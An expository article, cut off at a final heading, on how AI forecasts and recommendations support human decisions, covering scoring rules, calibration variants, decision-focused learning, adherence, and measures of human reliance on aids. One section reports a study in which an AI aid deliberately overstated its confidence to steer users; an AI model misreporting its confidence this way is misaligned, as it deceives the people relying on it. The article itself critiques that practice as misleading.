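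The three-group clinic shows how large the effect can be. With 99-to-1 weights, the best outputs for patients at 0.2 and 0.6 are 0.96 and 0.99. Suppose a network cannot yet distinguish these two groups and treats every patient in them as 0.4. Learning to separate the groups would reduce the ordinary penalty by about 0.086 per patient. It would reduce the weighted penalty, with the two weights scaled to average 1, by about 0.0045, a nineteenth as much. Raising both weights together would not help, because engineers would then have to shrink the network's training steps to match.

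A user with a threshold of 0.01 doesn't need to distinguish 0.2 from 0.6, since she should act in either case. The weak reward for telling them apart therefore matches her interests. Autor and colleagues think the problem arises because networks learn by taking small steps down the slope of the loss, and weighting distorts that slope. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because their experiments measured only the finished networks. They did find evidence against one rival explanation, that unweighted estimates are simply better. If that were true, the unweighted network would win even without adjustment, and it doesn't. They also note that the weighted loss rewards learning more strongly at extreme probabilities, so weighting might help where the early learning is very easy.

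The evidence comes from only two applications, both of which involve sorting images into several classes. For yes-or-no pneumonia diagnosis, earlier work by three of the same authors found an effect in the same direction, but it was too small to matter much in practice. The gains in utility are also smaller than the gains in weighted loss, and two of the four diseases show none, because a better probability changes a decision only when it crosses the threshold. The weights are also extreme, at eleven times Rosa's ratio of 9 to 1. Still, applying the weights after training never did worse on average, and it lets a clinic that learns its weights are wrong change a line of arithmetic instead of training a new network.

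### Forecasts for users the developer does not know

A developer who leaves the user's objective out of training still needs a way to score forecasts. The standard choice is a proper scoring rule, a penalty whose expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. One example, given in *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023), is the Brier score, (x − p)², where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For a patient whose true probability of disease is 0.2, a forecast of 0.2 has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16, and every other forecast has a higher one. The absolute difference between x and p is not a proper score. It gives a forecast of 0.2 an expected penalty of 0.32 and a forecast of 0 only 0.2, so a model trained on it would learn to forecast no chance of disease for this patient.

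A developer can also build a proper scoring rule from any user's losses by scoring the model on what that user loses by acting on its forecast. The rule for Rosa differs from the rule for Tom, and a model can do well on the Brier score while harming one of them.

Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case of this kind for a user with Rosa's threshold. Half of the events happen, and the forecaster reports only 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time. Its average Brier penalty is 0.2, lower than the 0.25 for always reporting 0.5. In the clinic, among patients with Rosa's threshold, the half with a forecast of 1 would take the treatment, and a tenth of the whole group would go untreated because they were ill but had a forecast of 0. The group's average loss would be 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, compared with 1 if they all ignored the forecasts and took the treatment. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no other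 single proper score rules out such cases.

The forecaster in this example is badly calibrated, since 20% of the patients it gives a probability of 0 are ill. Good calibration protects every user by limiting regret, which is how much worse a user does by following the forecasts than someone who knows only the overall frequency of the event. Kleinberg and colleagues show that, for anyone whose utilities lie between −1 and 1, total regret is at most four times the total calibration error. That error is the sum of the gaps between the number of cases the forecasts implied and the number that occurred.

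But calibration is a stricter requirement than users need. Suppose it rains on half of all days and a forecaster always says 50%, which is perfectly calibrated. If the forecaster instead goes slightly above 50% on each rainy day and slightly below it on each dry one, by a different tiny amount every time, each forecast value occurs only once. The frequency of rain at each value is then either 100% or 0%, so the calibration error is huge. Yet the new forecasts are slightly closer to the truth, and no user is worse off.

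U-calibration removes this oversensitivity. The U-calibration error is the largest total regret that any user with utilities between −1 and 1 could have from trusting the forecasts. If this error grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, every user's average regret shrinks towards zero, and no weaker condition guarantees this. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method for yes-or-no events whose expected error grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, so a hundred times as many forecasts produce only ten times the error. No method can achieve this rate for ordinary calibration. The forecaster therefore loses almost nothing by not knowing who will use the forecasts.

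Forecasts with many possible outcomes are harder to calibrate. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes a company that sells one model for identifying skin diseases to several healthcare providers, each with its own treatments and losses. The model would be fully calibrated if, among patients who get the same list of probabilities, each disease occurred as often as the list states. The data needed to achieve this grows exponentially with the number of diseases.

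Their alternative, decision calibration, covers a specified set of loss functions and the decision rules that go with them. It requires that the average loss a user calculates from the forecasts equal the average loss she actually suffers. This gives each user in the set two guarantees:

- Choosing the option with the lowest expected loss, by her own loss function, does at least as well on average as using a rule made for somebody else in the set.
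- She knows in advance how much she will lose on average.

In the three-group clinic, an aid that reported 0.15 for the middle group would still lead Tom to the right choices. But he would expect an average loss of 2.0 when his actual average loss would be 2.17, so the aid would not be decision calibrated for him.

The method of Zhao and colleagues needs far less data if every user chooses among a limited number of actions, and it improved decisions in tests on skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They caution that its guarantees hold on average over the population, not for each patient. The method may also take too much computing, since *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) finds decision calibration computationally inefficient even for users who have only two actions.

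None of this makes a forecast informative. The aid that gives every patient a forecast of 0.283 passes all of these tests except a comparison of its proper score with a better model's. Omniprediction, which Gopalan and colleagues introduced in *Omnipredictors* (2021), is a stricter standard. The developer chooses a family of loss functions and a benchmark class of models, such as all simple rules based on age and a blood test. An omnipredictor is a single model whose output, after an adjustment for any loss in the family, does about as well as the best benchmark model for that loss. *Oracle Efficient Online Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2023) explains that the adjustment uses only the forecast for the case at hand, so it takes much less computation than training a new model for each objective.

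The aid that reports 0.125 or 0.6 is not an omnipredictor if the benchmark class includes the rule "treat the middle and upper groups", because Rosa would lose 0.83 with that rule and 1 with the aid. The aid's forecast is also too low for the middle group, where 20% are ill. Multicalibration prevents such errors by requiring forecasts to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) reports that the original theorem showed a suitably multicalibrated model to be an omnipredictor for loss functions that are convex, bounded and free of sudden jumps. A later version also covers losses that are not convex, and requires only that the model be calibrated overall and unbiased with respect to the benchmark models.

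Developers can sometimes achieve part of this with isotonic regression, an old and simple tool that takes a model's scores and fits the rising curve that best matches the outcomes by squared error. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that the standard algorithm for isotonic regression is an omnipredictor relative to every other adjustment that preserves the order of the scores. A developer could use it to repair a model with every probability divided by ten, like the one in the biopsy example, for all its users at once.

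### When the objective belongs in the training

The case for neutral training weakens when the model is too simple to fit everything. Suppose the clinic can use only a checklist that sorts patients into two categories. Neutral training would merge the lower two groups, since 0.05 and 0.2 are closer together than 0.2 and 0.6, and Rosa would lose 1. Training on Rosa's objective would merge the upper two instead, which would reduce her loss to 0.83 but raise Tom's from 2.17 to 2.83.

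The general approach, called decision-focused learning, scores a model in training by the quality of the decisions that follow from its forecasts rather than by the forecasts' accuracy. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) illustrates this with a choice between two routes, one with a fixed cost of 1 and the other with a cost that depends on conditions such as the weather. The relationship between conditions and cost is curved, but the developer fits a straight line to it. With the best-fitting line, the driver switches routes when the measure of conditions reaches 4, although the right point is about 1. A line that fits the data much worse puts the switch at the right point.

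Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the truth, which is a different fault from a misspecified objective. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) proves that building the objective into training gives better decisions when the model is misspecified. When the model can match the truth and has enough data, estimating first and optimising afterwards gives lower regret, both on average and across the whole distribution. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020), in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, had already found that separate estimation can learn good decisions much faster in problems with linear costs. Liu's explanation is that turning a forecast into a decision discards information. A patient's outcome can improve an estimate of 0.6 without changing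 anybody's treatment, and training on decisions alone ignores such improvements. Ignoring them helps a misspecified model, which can't fit everything, but makes a well-specified one learn more slowly. This may partly explain why Autor and colleagues' large image networks did better with neutral training.

Knowing the objective can help even if the developer keeps it out of training. Liu recommends collecting data where the decision is in doubt. For Rosa, this means collecting data on more patients with probabilities near 0.1 and fewer near 0.6.

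The strongest field evidence for decision-focused learning comes from India, where the charity ARMMAN sends automated health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and health workers can call only a few of them each week. *Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 9,000 women in three equal groups. One group got no calls from health workers. In each of the other two, a model chose 300 women to call each week for six weeks. Both models used the same kind of network to predict how likely each woman was to start or stop listening, with and without a call. The developers trained one model to predict accurately and the other to maximise the total listening that its list of calls would produce.

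Compared with making no calls, the accuracy-trained model reduced the cumulative drop in listening by 10% and the decision-focused model by 31%. The number of calls was the same, so the difference came from whom the health workers called. The network had to predict each woman's behaviour from facts such as her age, income and language, which probably cannot determine it. In theory, decision-focused training does better on such problems. The charity also had one objective and one budget, so a developer who built in that objective did not have to choose between users with different objectives, such as Rosa and Tom.

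The health workers received a list of women to call, with no probabilities. If they had received the probabilities instead, they would have had to combine four of them for each of 3,000 women and work out the best use of 300 calls, this week and in later ones, which nobody could do by hand.

Patients can get even the clinic's much easier calculation wrong. Suppose they take any probability below 50% to mean that they are probably fine, and refuse treatment. Patients like Rosa would then go untreated in the middle group and lose an average of 1.17, compared with 0.83 if they had followed the recommendation to treat. For them the recommendation is better than the forecast, although it contains less information. The same mistake happens to give patients like Tom the right choice in every group, and they would lose an average of 2.17.

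The software can apply each patient's own threshold to the neutral forecast, so that neither has to do the calculation. For a forecast of 20%, it would show "treat" to Rosa and "don't treat" to Tom. Their average losses would be 0.83 and 2.17, the lowest either can reach with this aid. But somebody would first have to find out that Tom's loss from treatment is 4.

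## Is the best decision also the best advice?

Suppose the software has the correct value of Tom's loss from treatment, 4, and can compute his best decision. His health still depends on what he does, and he may ignore the recommendation, or follow it for a week and then stop. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a World Health Organization finding that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness is as low as 50%. It also cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.8%.

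When people don't always follow advice, this often changes which advice is good for a plan with several steps. For a single decision, it can simply make the same good advice work less often.

### A plan that people abandon

Ana works in a shop and asks an aid how to improve her situation. If she carries on as usual, her payoff is 4. Plan X is to leave the job for a training course and then finish the course. Its payoff is 10 if she takes both steps, but −4 if she leaves the job and drops out. Plan Y is to ask for a transfer to a better shop. It takes one step and has a payoff of 6, so X is the best decision.

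But suppose Ana takes each recommended step with probability q and otherwise follows habit, keeping her job at the first step and dropping out at the second. Starting the course is then worth 10q − 4(1 − q) = 14q − 4. The course is the better advice only if this exceeds the 6 she would get from the transfer, which requires q to be above 5/7, or about 0.71. If q is below 4/7, recommending the course is worse than giving her no advice, because starting it is worth less than the 4 she already has.

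| Chance of taking each step (q) | Payoff if the aid recommends X | Payoff if the aid recommends Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.86 | 4.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.50 | 5.00 |
| 0.6 | 4.24 | 5.20 |
| 0.7 | 5.26 | 5.40 |
| 0.8 | 6.56 | 5.60 |
| 1 | 10 | 6 |

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet give the general model. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation, and θ is the adherence level, which is q in Ana's case. The policy a person carries out is a mixture:

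policy carried out = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × habitual policy

To find the best recommendation, the designer replaces each action with what happens when the aid recommends it, which is the action itself with probability θ and the habit otherwise. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of choices made in sequence, which existing algorithms can solve. Ana's 14q − 4 is a small case of this. Advice chosen this way never gets worse as adherence rises, and it never does worse than habit, since the aid can always recommend the habit. Neither holds if the aid always recommends the course. As q rises from 0 to 0.3, Ana's payoff from that advice falls from 4 to 2.86.

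Even rare lapses can do great harm. If dropping out had a payoff of −10,000 and Ana took 99% of the steps recommended to her, the advice to take the course would have an expected payoff of about −89. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence level below 100%, there are problems in which recommending the best policy leaves people worse off than their habits would, by an arbitrarily large amount. In the example behind the proof, the recommended policy gains a single bonus of 0.1 by passing through a situation that the person normally avoids and handles badly. They compare this to a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. In one version of the example, recommending the policy is better than leaving people to their habits only if adherence is above 95%.

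These are worst cases, built to prove a point, but the same paper reports more ordinary losses from a simulation of machine maintenance. When the operator's habit was never to repair the machine, ignoring adherence left the return up to 13% below the achievable level, though it caused no loss at adherence levels of 0.88 or more. When the operator habitually repaired the machine once it had broken down, the largest loss was 4%. A designer therefore needs to know both how often people don't follow the advice and what they do instead.

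The best advice also depends on whether the same people lapse every time. Suppose 60% of users do everything the aid recommends and 40% ignore it entirely. Average adherence is 0.6, and at that level the transfer has the higher value in the table. But nobody in this group drops out halfway, so the course yields 7.6 on average and the transfer 5.2. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove their result for lapses that are random and independent from one step to the next, and leave open what to recommend otherwise.

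Adherence changes the best advice to Ana because the first step puts her in a situation where her habits do harm. A clinic can ignore adherence if its patients arrive independently, each needs only one decision, and its doctor is equally likely to follow any recommendation. If some recommendations are easier to accept than others, adherence matters even for a single step. Suppose everyone who starts the course finishes it, but only 20% of users would start it if advised to, while 90% would ask for the transfer if advised to. Recommending the course then has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, compared with 5.8 for recommending the transfer.

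### Advice that is hard to refuse

Ana's lapses carry no information about which plan is better, but a doctor who overrides an aid may have noticed something the software missed. In that case, following the aid more closely can do harm.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a person who treats the recommendation as a reference point. If she departs from it and is wrong, she suffers an extra loss on top of the ordinary one. For example, a judge who releases a defendant against a recommendation to jail him may face a public outcry if the defendant then commits a crime. McLaughlin and Spiess also derive the extra loss from loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses relative to a reference point more heavily than gains.

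In the original clinic, such advice can be worse than none. Suppose the doctor has no software, but her examination is as accurate as aid A. She treats the patients with a positive result and loses 0.54 on average. The clinic then installs an aid whose only information is that 20% of patients are ill. Since 0.2 is above the treatment threshold of 0.1, the aid recommends treatment for everyone. This is the best decision based on that information, but it gives the doctor no new information.

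After a negative examination, a patient has a 0.030 chance of disease and should go home. But if he is ill, the doctor will have missed a case for which the computer recommended treatment. If that prospect feels worse to her than an additional loss of about 23, she will treat him anyway. She then treats everybody, and the average loss rises from 0.54 to 1.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that reluctance of this kind always increases adherence and never improves decisions as measured by the original objective. The result is theoretical, but they cite Albright's research on bail decisions, which found that recommendations change how judges weigh risks. They propose, among other remedies, that the aid return "don't know" when it is uncertain, which would leave this doctor free to use her examination.

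Another example shows that the best recommendation can differ from the best decision even if the doctor feels no reluctance. The doctor and the aid each have a reading between 0 and 1. The readings are independent, every value is equally likely, and the patient is ill exactly when the two add up to at least 1. The aid's reading therefore equals the probability of disease for someone who knows only that reading. With Rosa's losses, an aid that decides alone should treat when its reading is above 0.1. But an aid that only advises should recommend treatment when its reading is above 0.5, because an even split gives the doctor more information to combine with her own reading.

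Counting 1 for each needless treatment and 9 for each missed case, the doctor's average loss is 0.45 without the aid, 0.37 if the aid recommends treatment when the probability of disease is above 0.1, and 0.225 if the cut-off is 0.5. These figures assume that she knows the rule and uses it well. If she simply obeyed the aid, she would lose 0.45 with the 0.1 cut-off and 1.25 with the 0.5 cut-off. The 0.5 cut-off is therefore best only if she combines the recommendation with her own judgment, since simply obeying it is much worse than having no aid.

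A doctor's reluctance to contradict the aid is a reason for it to recommend treatment even less often. McLaughlin and Spiess prove this for small amounts of reluctance, under some regularity conditions. In the example, the best cut-off would rise only from 0.5 to about 0.53, even for a doctor who never went against a "treat" recommendation.

### Advice that stops people looking

A doctor who gets a risk score can still order a test before she decides, and the score affects whether she orders one. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a perfectly rational person who must spend time and effort to get more information. They measure the quality of that person's final decision without subtracting the time and effort, as a patient or a hospital might.

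In their main example, treatment has a payoff of 3 for the 10% of patients who are severely ill, 1 for the 30% who are mildly ill, and −3 for the remaining 60%, whom it harms. Leaving a patient untreated has a payoff of 0. The more a doctor's investigation reduces her uncertainty, the more effort it takes. Without an aid, she finds it worthwhile to investigate, and her decisions yield an average payoff of 0.364 per patient before subtracting 0.244 for her effort.

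Now an aid identifies every severe case with certainty. The doctor treats those patients, which is worth 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Treatment would harm two in three of the remaining patients and help the others only a little, so she stops investigating and treats none of them. Although neither she nor the aid makes an error, the quality of her decisions falls 17.6%, from 0.364 to 0.300, because the mildly ill patients she used to find now go untreated.

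This is consistent with the earlier result that information can't hurt someone who uses it correctly, because the two results concern different objectives. The advice raises the doctor's own payoff, after subtracting her effort, from 0.120 to 0.300, but it leaves her patients, who don't bear the effort of investigating, worse off.

Chen and colleagues show that, in their model, advice never lowers the quality of a rational person's final decision if the only unknown is whether the patient is ill or healthy. This holds whatever the person's options and payoffs. Advice can do harm only when there are at least three possible states, because ruling one out can then make it seem pointless to distinguish the others. Making the advice more informative doesn't reliably fix this. Whenever a signal does this kind of harm, information can be added step by step in a way that makes decisions worse before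 it makes them better. Their examples are calculations, and how often this happens in real clinics is unknown. They recommend that anyone auditing an aid track follow-up tests and record reviews as well as final choices.

### When two opinions don't add up

Doctors who have their own opinion have to combine it with the aid's. Calibration makes a forecast reliable for someone who relies on it alone, but it doesn't guarantee that the two opinions will combine sensibly.

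*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) assumes that a rational user's choices are monotone, meaning that if she would treat a patient at some level of her own confidence and the aid's, she would also treat him if either were higher. The paper proves that in some cases every monotone way of combining the two confidence levels is worse than the best possible way, even though the aid is perfectly calibrated and the user's own confidence rises with the true risk.

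A clinic of patients like Tom, whose treatment threshold is 0.4, could be such a case. Suppose the four combinations in this table are equally common, and each cell gives the share of patients who are ill.

| | Aid reports 35% | Aid reports 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor less worried | 10% | 60% |
| Doctor more worried | 60% | 30% |

The aid is calibrated, since 35% of patients in the first column and 45% in the second are ill. The doctor's worry is also informative, with 35% ill in the top row and 45% in the bottom one. But when the aid and the doctor both give a warning, the same harmless symptom may have caused both, and only 30% of those patients are ill. The best policy is to treat when there is exactly one warning, for an average loss of 3. A doctor who treats on one warning will also treat on two, and the lowest average loss she can reach with a monotone rule is 3.25. She could do better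 if she had the table, but without it she would have to learn from experience that patients with two warnings are less likely to be ill than patients with one.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call confidence values "human-aligned" if the true risk never falls when the user's confidence, the aid's, or both go up. One way to achieve this is to calibrate the aid separately at each level of the user's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. The aid here would first ask the doctor how worried she was. If she was more worried, it would report 60% where it used to report 35%, and 30% where it used to report 45%. In experiments on four tasks, people tended to decide better on the tasks where the aid's confidence was better aligned with their own. This suggests that alignment helps but doesn't prove it, because the comparison was between different tasks.

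### Advising only when it helps

An aid that asks for the user's opinion first can also decide whether to give any advice. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online participants. Each participant read descriptions of 50 real criminal defendants and estimated the chance that each, if released before trial, would commit a crime or fail to appear in court. An algorithm estimated the same chance. A separate model, trained on earlier participants' guesses, predicted whether the algorithm's estimate was more accurate than the participant's. If so, the participant saw the algorithm's estimate and could revise their own.

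The researchers compared this with showing the estimate never, always, at random, or exactly when it was more accurate. The last option requires knowing the outcomes. In the table, an error is the gap between the final guess and the outcome (0 or 1), and higher scores are better.

| When participants saw the estimate | 1 − error², average | 1 − error, average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 0.560 |
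| At random | 0.755 | 0.578 |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.578 |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.622 |
| Exactly when it was more accurate | 0.825 | 0.653 |

Selective advice beat constant advice on both measures, although participants saw the estimate in only 37% of cases. The gain is small in the first column and larger in the second. The larger gain is less trustworthy because absolute error is not a proper score and can reward people for exaggerating.

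Participants also followed advice more often when they received less of it, even when Noti and Chen gave it at random. Those who always saw the algorithm's estimate adopted it exactly in only 31% of the cases where it differed from their own, compared with 74% under selective advice. Constant advice also discouraged useful guesses of zero risk. Participants working alone guessed zero 10.5% of the time, and these guesses were more accurate than their average guess. The algorithm never estimated zero, and participants who saw all its estimates almost never did either, while those given selective advice still did.

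Whether selective advice was better still depends on the objective. Noti and Chen counted a guess above 30% as a prediction that the defendant would violate the terms of release. By that standard, selective advice reduced false alarms from 38% to 23% of the defendants who complied, but it raised misses from 42% to 51% of those who didn't. About a third of the defendants violated their terms, so at this cut-off, constant advice would be better for anyone who thinks a miss is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The participants were not judges, and judges may respond differently.

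### Is it honest to adapt advice to the user?

An aid that recommends the transfer to Ana because it predicts she would drop out of the course has judged her character without asking her. If she believes it recommended the best plan, it has also misled her. She might have finished the course with some help, and now she won't look for any. These objections are serious, especially when the aid alters the facts it gives her as well as its recommendation.

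Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020), in *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, asked people about a choice much like Ana's. They could show users goal-directed advice, which is more likely to succeed if followed, or adoption-directed advice, which is less likely to succeed but easier to follow, so more people follow it. In one example, a roundabout route to the airport gave drivers a 90% chance of catching their flight, but only 15% would take it. The percentages were swapped for the direct route. Other participants considered investments, training for a race, or a healthier lifestyle. Of the 817 people in the final analysis, 81% preferred to show the goal-directed advice. The share was similar whether they answered as the app's developer, as its user, or as a judge of which advice was more ethical. Some said that an app is responsible for the quality of its advice, and users for whether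 they follow it.

The survey is weaker evidence against adapting advice than it looks. Multiplying the two percentages gives 13.5% for either route, so participants who chose the goal-directed route gave up almost nothing. Nobody had to choose between candid advice and advice that would help many more people. Drivers who ignored the better route were also no worse off for seeing it, whereas Ana can end up with −4 by following good advice halfway. That loss is harder to call purely her responsibility if the aid could predict it. The researchers also excluded about half of the original 1,589 participants, many of them for misunderstanding how the two percentages were related.

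*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, reports that people gave better final answers when an AI aid overstated its confidence, a more troubling result for anyone who values candour. Participants answered questions with two possible answers, such as whether a comment was sarcastic, and could revise their answers after seeing advice that was right about 80% of the time. They changed their answers only about half of the time, and their final accuracy was between 74% and 77%, so most would have done better to copy the advice. The researchers used a statistical model of how people respond to advice to choose how confident the aid should appear. Overstating its confidence helped even though the original confidence was roughly calibrated.

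Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that this can mislead users, and they don't propose it for practical use. The benefit also might not last. Participants got no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't find out that the aid was exaggerating. Someone who used it every day might notice and begin to discount everything it reported.

The exaggeration also suits only one objective. The method never changes which answer looks more likely, so it does no direct harm to a user who acts on whichever answer is above 50%. Rosa, however, acts when the risk is above 10%. One illustrative setting of the method would display a true 20% risk of disease as 8%. She would then refuse a treatment she should take, and her expected loss would double from 1 to 2. A false probability chosen to help one kind of user can mislead another, and neither can correct it without knowing how the aid altered it.

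The aid can adapt a recommendation without saying anything false. It could tell Ana that the course is the best plan if she finishes it, that people who drop out end up worse off than if they had never started, and that the transfer is the better choice unless she has at least a 5/7 chance of taking each step. This also lets her use what she knows about herself. Suppose half of the users have a q of 0.8 and the other half have a q of 0.4. Recommending the transfer to everyone yields 5.20 on average, and recommending the course to everyone yields 4.80. If users know which group they are in and choose accordingly, they average 5.68.

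If they all believe they are the type who finishes, they will all choose the course and average 4.80, which is worse than if the aid had simply recommended the transfer. Good evidence that people like Ana overestimate themselves is therefore a reason for the aid to recommend the transfer, but it can give her that evidence along with the recommendation.

Selective advice can meet the same standard. Noti and Chen kept the algorithm that estimates risk separate from the model that decides when to show the estimate, so that the estimates would stay accurate and only their timing would depend on the user. If users are told about this policy, withholding an estimate is honest too, because they know it means their own guess is probably at least as good. Overstated confidence can't be defended this way, because it stops working once users are told about it. Some users may make less accurate decisions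 if the aid doesn't exaggerate its confidence.

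## How can one tell how far advised decisions fall short?

To measure how much people lose by the way they use an aid's advice, a researcher has to work out how well someone could have done with the same information.

### The score a rational user would reach

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a way to measure this shortfall in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They consider a person who answers on her own, sees the aid's answer, and then submits one of the two. They then imagine a rational user in her place who sees everything she sees, knows how often each answer is right in cases of that kind, and submits the one with the higher expected payoff. This rational user's average payoff is the rational benchmark.

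Suppose a researcher shows Maya 1,000 X-rays and pays her $1 for each one she correctly labels as showing a fracture or not. She and the aid disagree on 400 X-rays, so exactly one of the two is right each time. Half of those 400 X-rays are sharp and half are blurred, and Maya can tell which are which.

| | X-rays | Maya right on her own | Aid right |
|---|---|---|---|
| They agree | 600 | 540 | 540 |
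| They disagree, sharp image | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| They disagree, blurred image | 200 | 140 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 720 | 760 |

The rational baseline is the payoff from always using the better of Maya's answers and the aid's, here the aid's, for $760. The rational user does better by taking the aid's answer on the sharp images and Maya's on the blurred ones, which pays 540 + 160 + 140 = $840. The $80 difference is the value of rational complementation, the most that choosing between the two answers case by case can add. The appropriate level of reliance is the share of disagreements in which the rational user takes the aid's answer, here 200 out of 400, or 50%.

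The real Maya takes the aid's answer in 150 of the 200 sharp cases and 150 of the 200 blurred ones, and within each group she is no more likely to take it when it is right than when it is wrong. She earns $750, which is $30 more than she would earn alone, $10 less than the aid would earn alone, and $90 less than the benchmark.

### Wrong beliefs and wrong choices

Guo and colleagues split the $90 by imagining someone who follows the aid in 75% of disagreements, as Maya does, but chooses the best cases for it. This person would follow the aid on all the sharp images and half of the blurred ones, and would earn $800. The $40 between $840 and $800 is Maya's reliance loss, which comes from following the aid too often. The other $50 is her discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

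Correcting only the first fault can make things worse. If Maya followed the aid in 100 sharp cases and 100 blurred ones, her level of reliance would be exactly right, but she would earn only $740. When they disagree, the aid is right slightly more often than she is, and she can't tell when it is likely to be wrong, so trusting it less costs her money.

The split shows how Maya loses the money but not why. Her beliefs about the aid may be wrong, or she may choose badly given what she believes. To separate the two, the researcher can ask her before each choice how likely the aid is to be right. Suppose she answers 55% for every disagreement, which is the aid's average accuracy over all 400. Given that belief, her best choice is to follow the aid every time, which would earn her $760. So $80 of her $90 shortfall comes from a belief that ignores the blurring, and $10 comes from not acting on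 that belief. If she had answered 80% for sharp images and 30% for blurred ones, her beliefs would be correct and the whole $90 would come from her choices.

Someone with the first problem needs to learn how the aid performs on blurred images. Guo and colleagues suggest that someone with the second problem may not understand the payoffs, or that the researcher may have assumed a utility function that isn't hers.

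Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments. In one, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants estimated the probability that a defendant would be rearrested and also gave a yes-or-no prediction. On the same payoff scale, participants did better with the probabilities than with the predictions, so some of the loss seems to arise when people turn their beliefs into choices.

In another study, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They scored higher than they or the AI did alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal's team had found no benefit from having the AI explain its answers, and suspected that explanations made people follow it too often. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their scores only slightly and that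 most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

An aid's stated confidence can help with this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated their correct answers from their wrong ones. The better an AI's confidence separated them, the more likely participants were to beat both the AI and their own first answers.

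The benchmark is hard to estimate when no two cases are alike, as with written questions. The main reanalysis treats every case as its own kind, so the imaginary user in effect knows who was right each time. For Maya, this would raise the benchmark from $840 to $940 and greatly exaggerate her discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this method gives an upper bound. They repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped together, which gives a lower bound, and report that their conclusions held.

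### "Followed the AI when it was right"

Researchers often define appropriate reliance as accepting the AI's answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. By this definition, the rational user makes 100 errors, accepting 40 wrong answers on the sharp images and rejecting 60 right ones on the blurred images. Nobody with her information could expect to do better, but the measure compares her with someone who already knows the answers. It also treats accepting an answer that was 49% likely to be right the same as accepting one that was 5% likely, if both turn out wrong.

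It can also lead to contradictory conclusions, which Guo and colleagues find in published studies. Maya should follow the aid more on sharp images and less on blurred ones, but a researcher couldn't tell this from her overall earnings or error counts. She earned less than the aid would have earned alone, so the researcher might conclude that she should follow it more. But 135 of her 190 wrong answers in the disagreements came from accepting the aid's mistakes, so the researcher might also conclude that she should follow it less.

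The counts can still be used to work out whether a person and an aid together beat either one alone. Maya replaces the aid's wrong answer with her right one 45 times and its right answer with her wrong one 55 times, so she ends up $10 below the aid. The aid corrects her 165 times and misleads her 135 times, so she ends up $30 above her own unaided score. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) derive general conditions under which a pair beats both of its members. In seven clinical case studies, they also describe a "dominance trap", in which an aid that is much better than its users leads them to correct fewer of its errors, so the partnership can fail to beat the aid alone.

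### What participants need to know

Suppose the researcher had never told Maya about the dollar for each correct label. Maya might label an X-ray as fractured whenever the probability was above 10%, because she thinks a missed fracture is much worse than a needless cast. She would seem to make many mistakes if the researcher graded her on accuracy, but her choices would be right for her own objective. Someone who wanted to be accurate but overestimated the risk of fracture could give the same labels. The researcher couldn't tell from the labels which explanation applied to Maya, and an average over many participants would combine answers from people with different objectives.

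Hullman and colleagues hold that an experiment can show that people chose badly only if it gave them enough information to identify the best choice. They examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 met this standard in any condition. People in the other 29 may well have made real mistakes, but the designs of those studies can't establish that they did.

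Telling people the payoffs isn't enough to make the standard fair. If Maya never saw how the aid performed on blurred images, she had no way to know that it was right only 30% of the time when they disagreed, and $840 would be an unfair standard for her. Researchers can show participants a sample of past cases with the answers, and compare their decisions with those a rational person would make after learning from the same sample. They can also ask for probabilities instead of choices, pay participants by a proper scoring rule, and use those probabilities to work out the best choice for any objective.

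### An experiment with sepsis doctors

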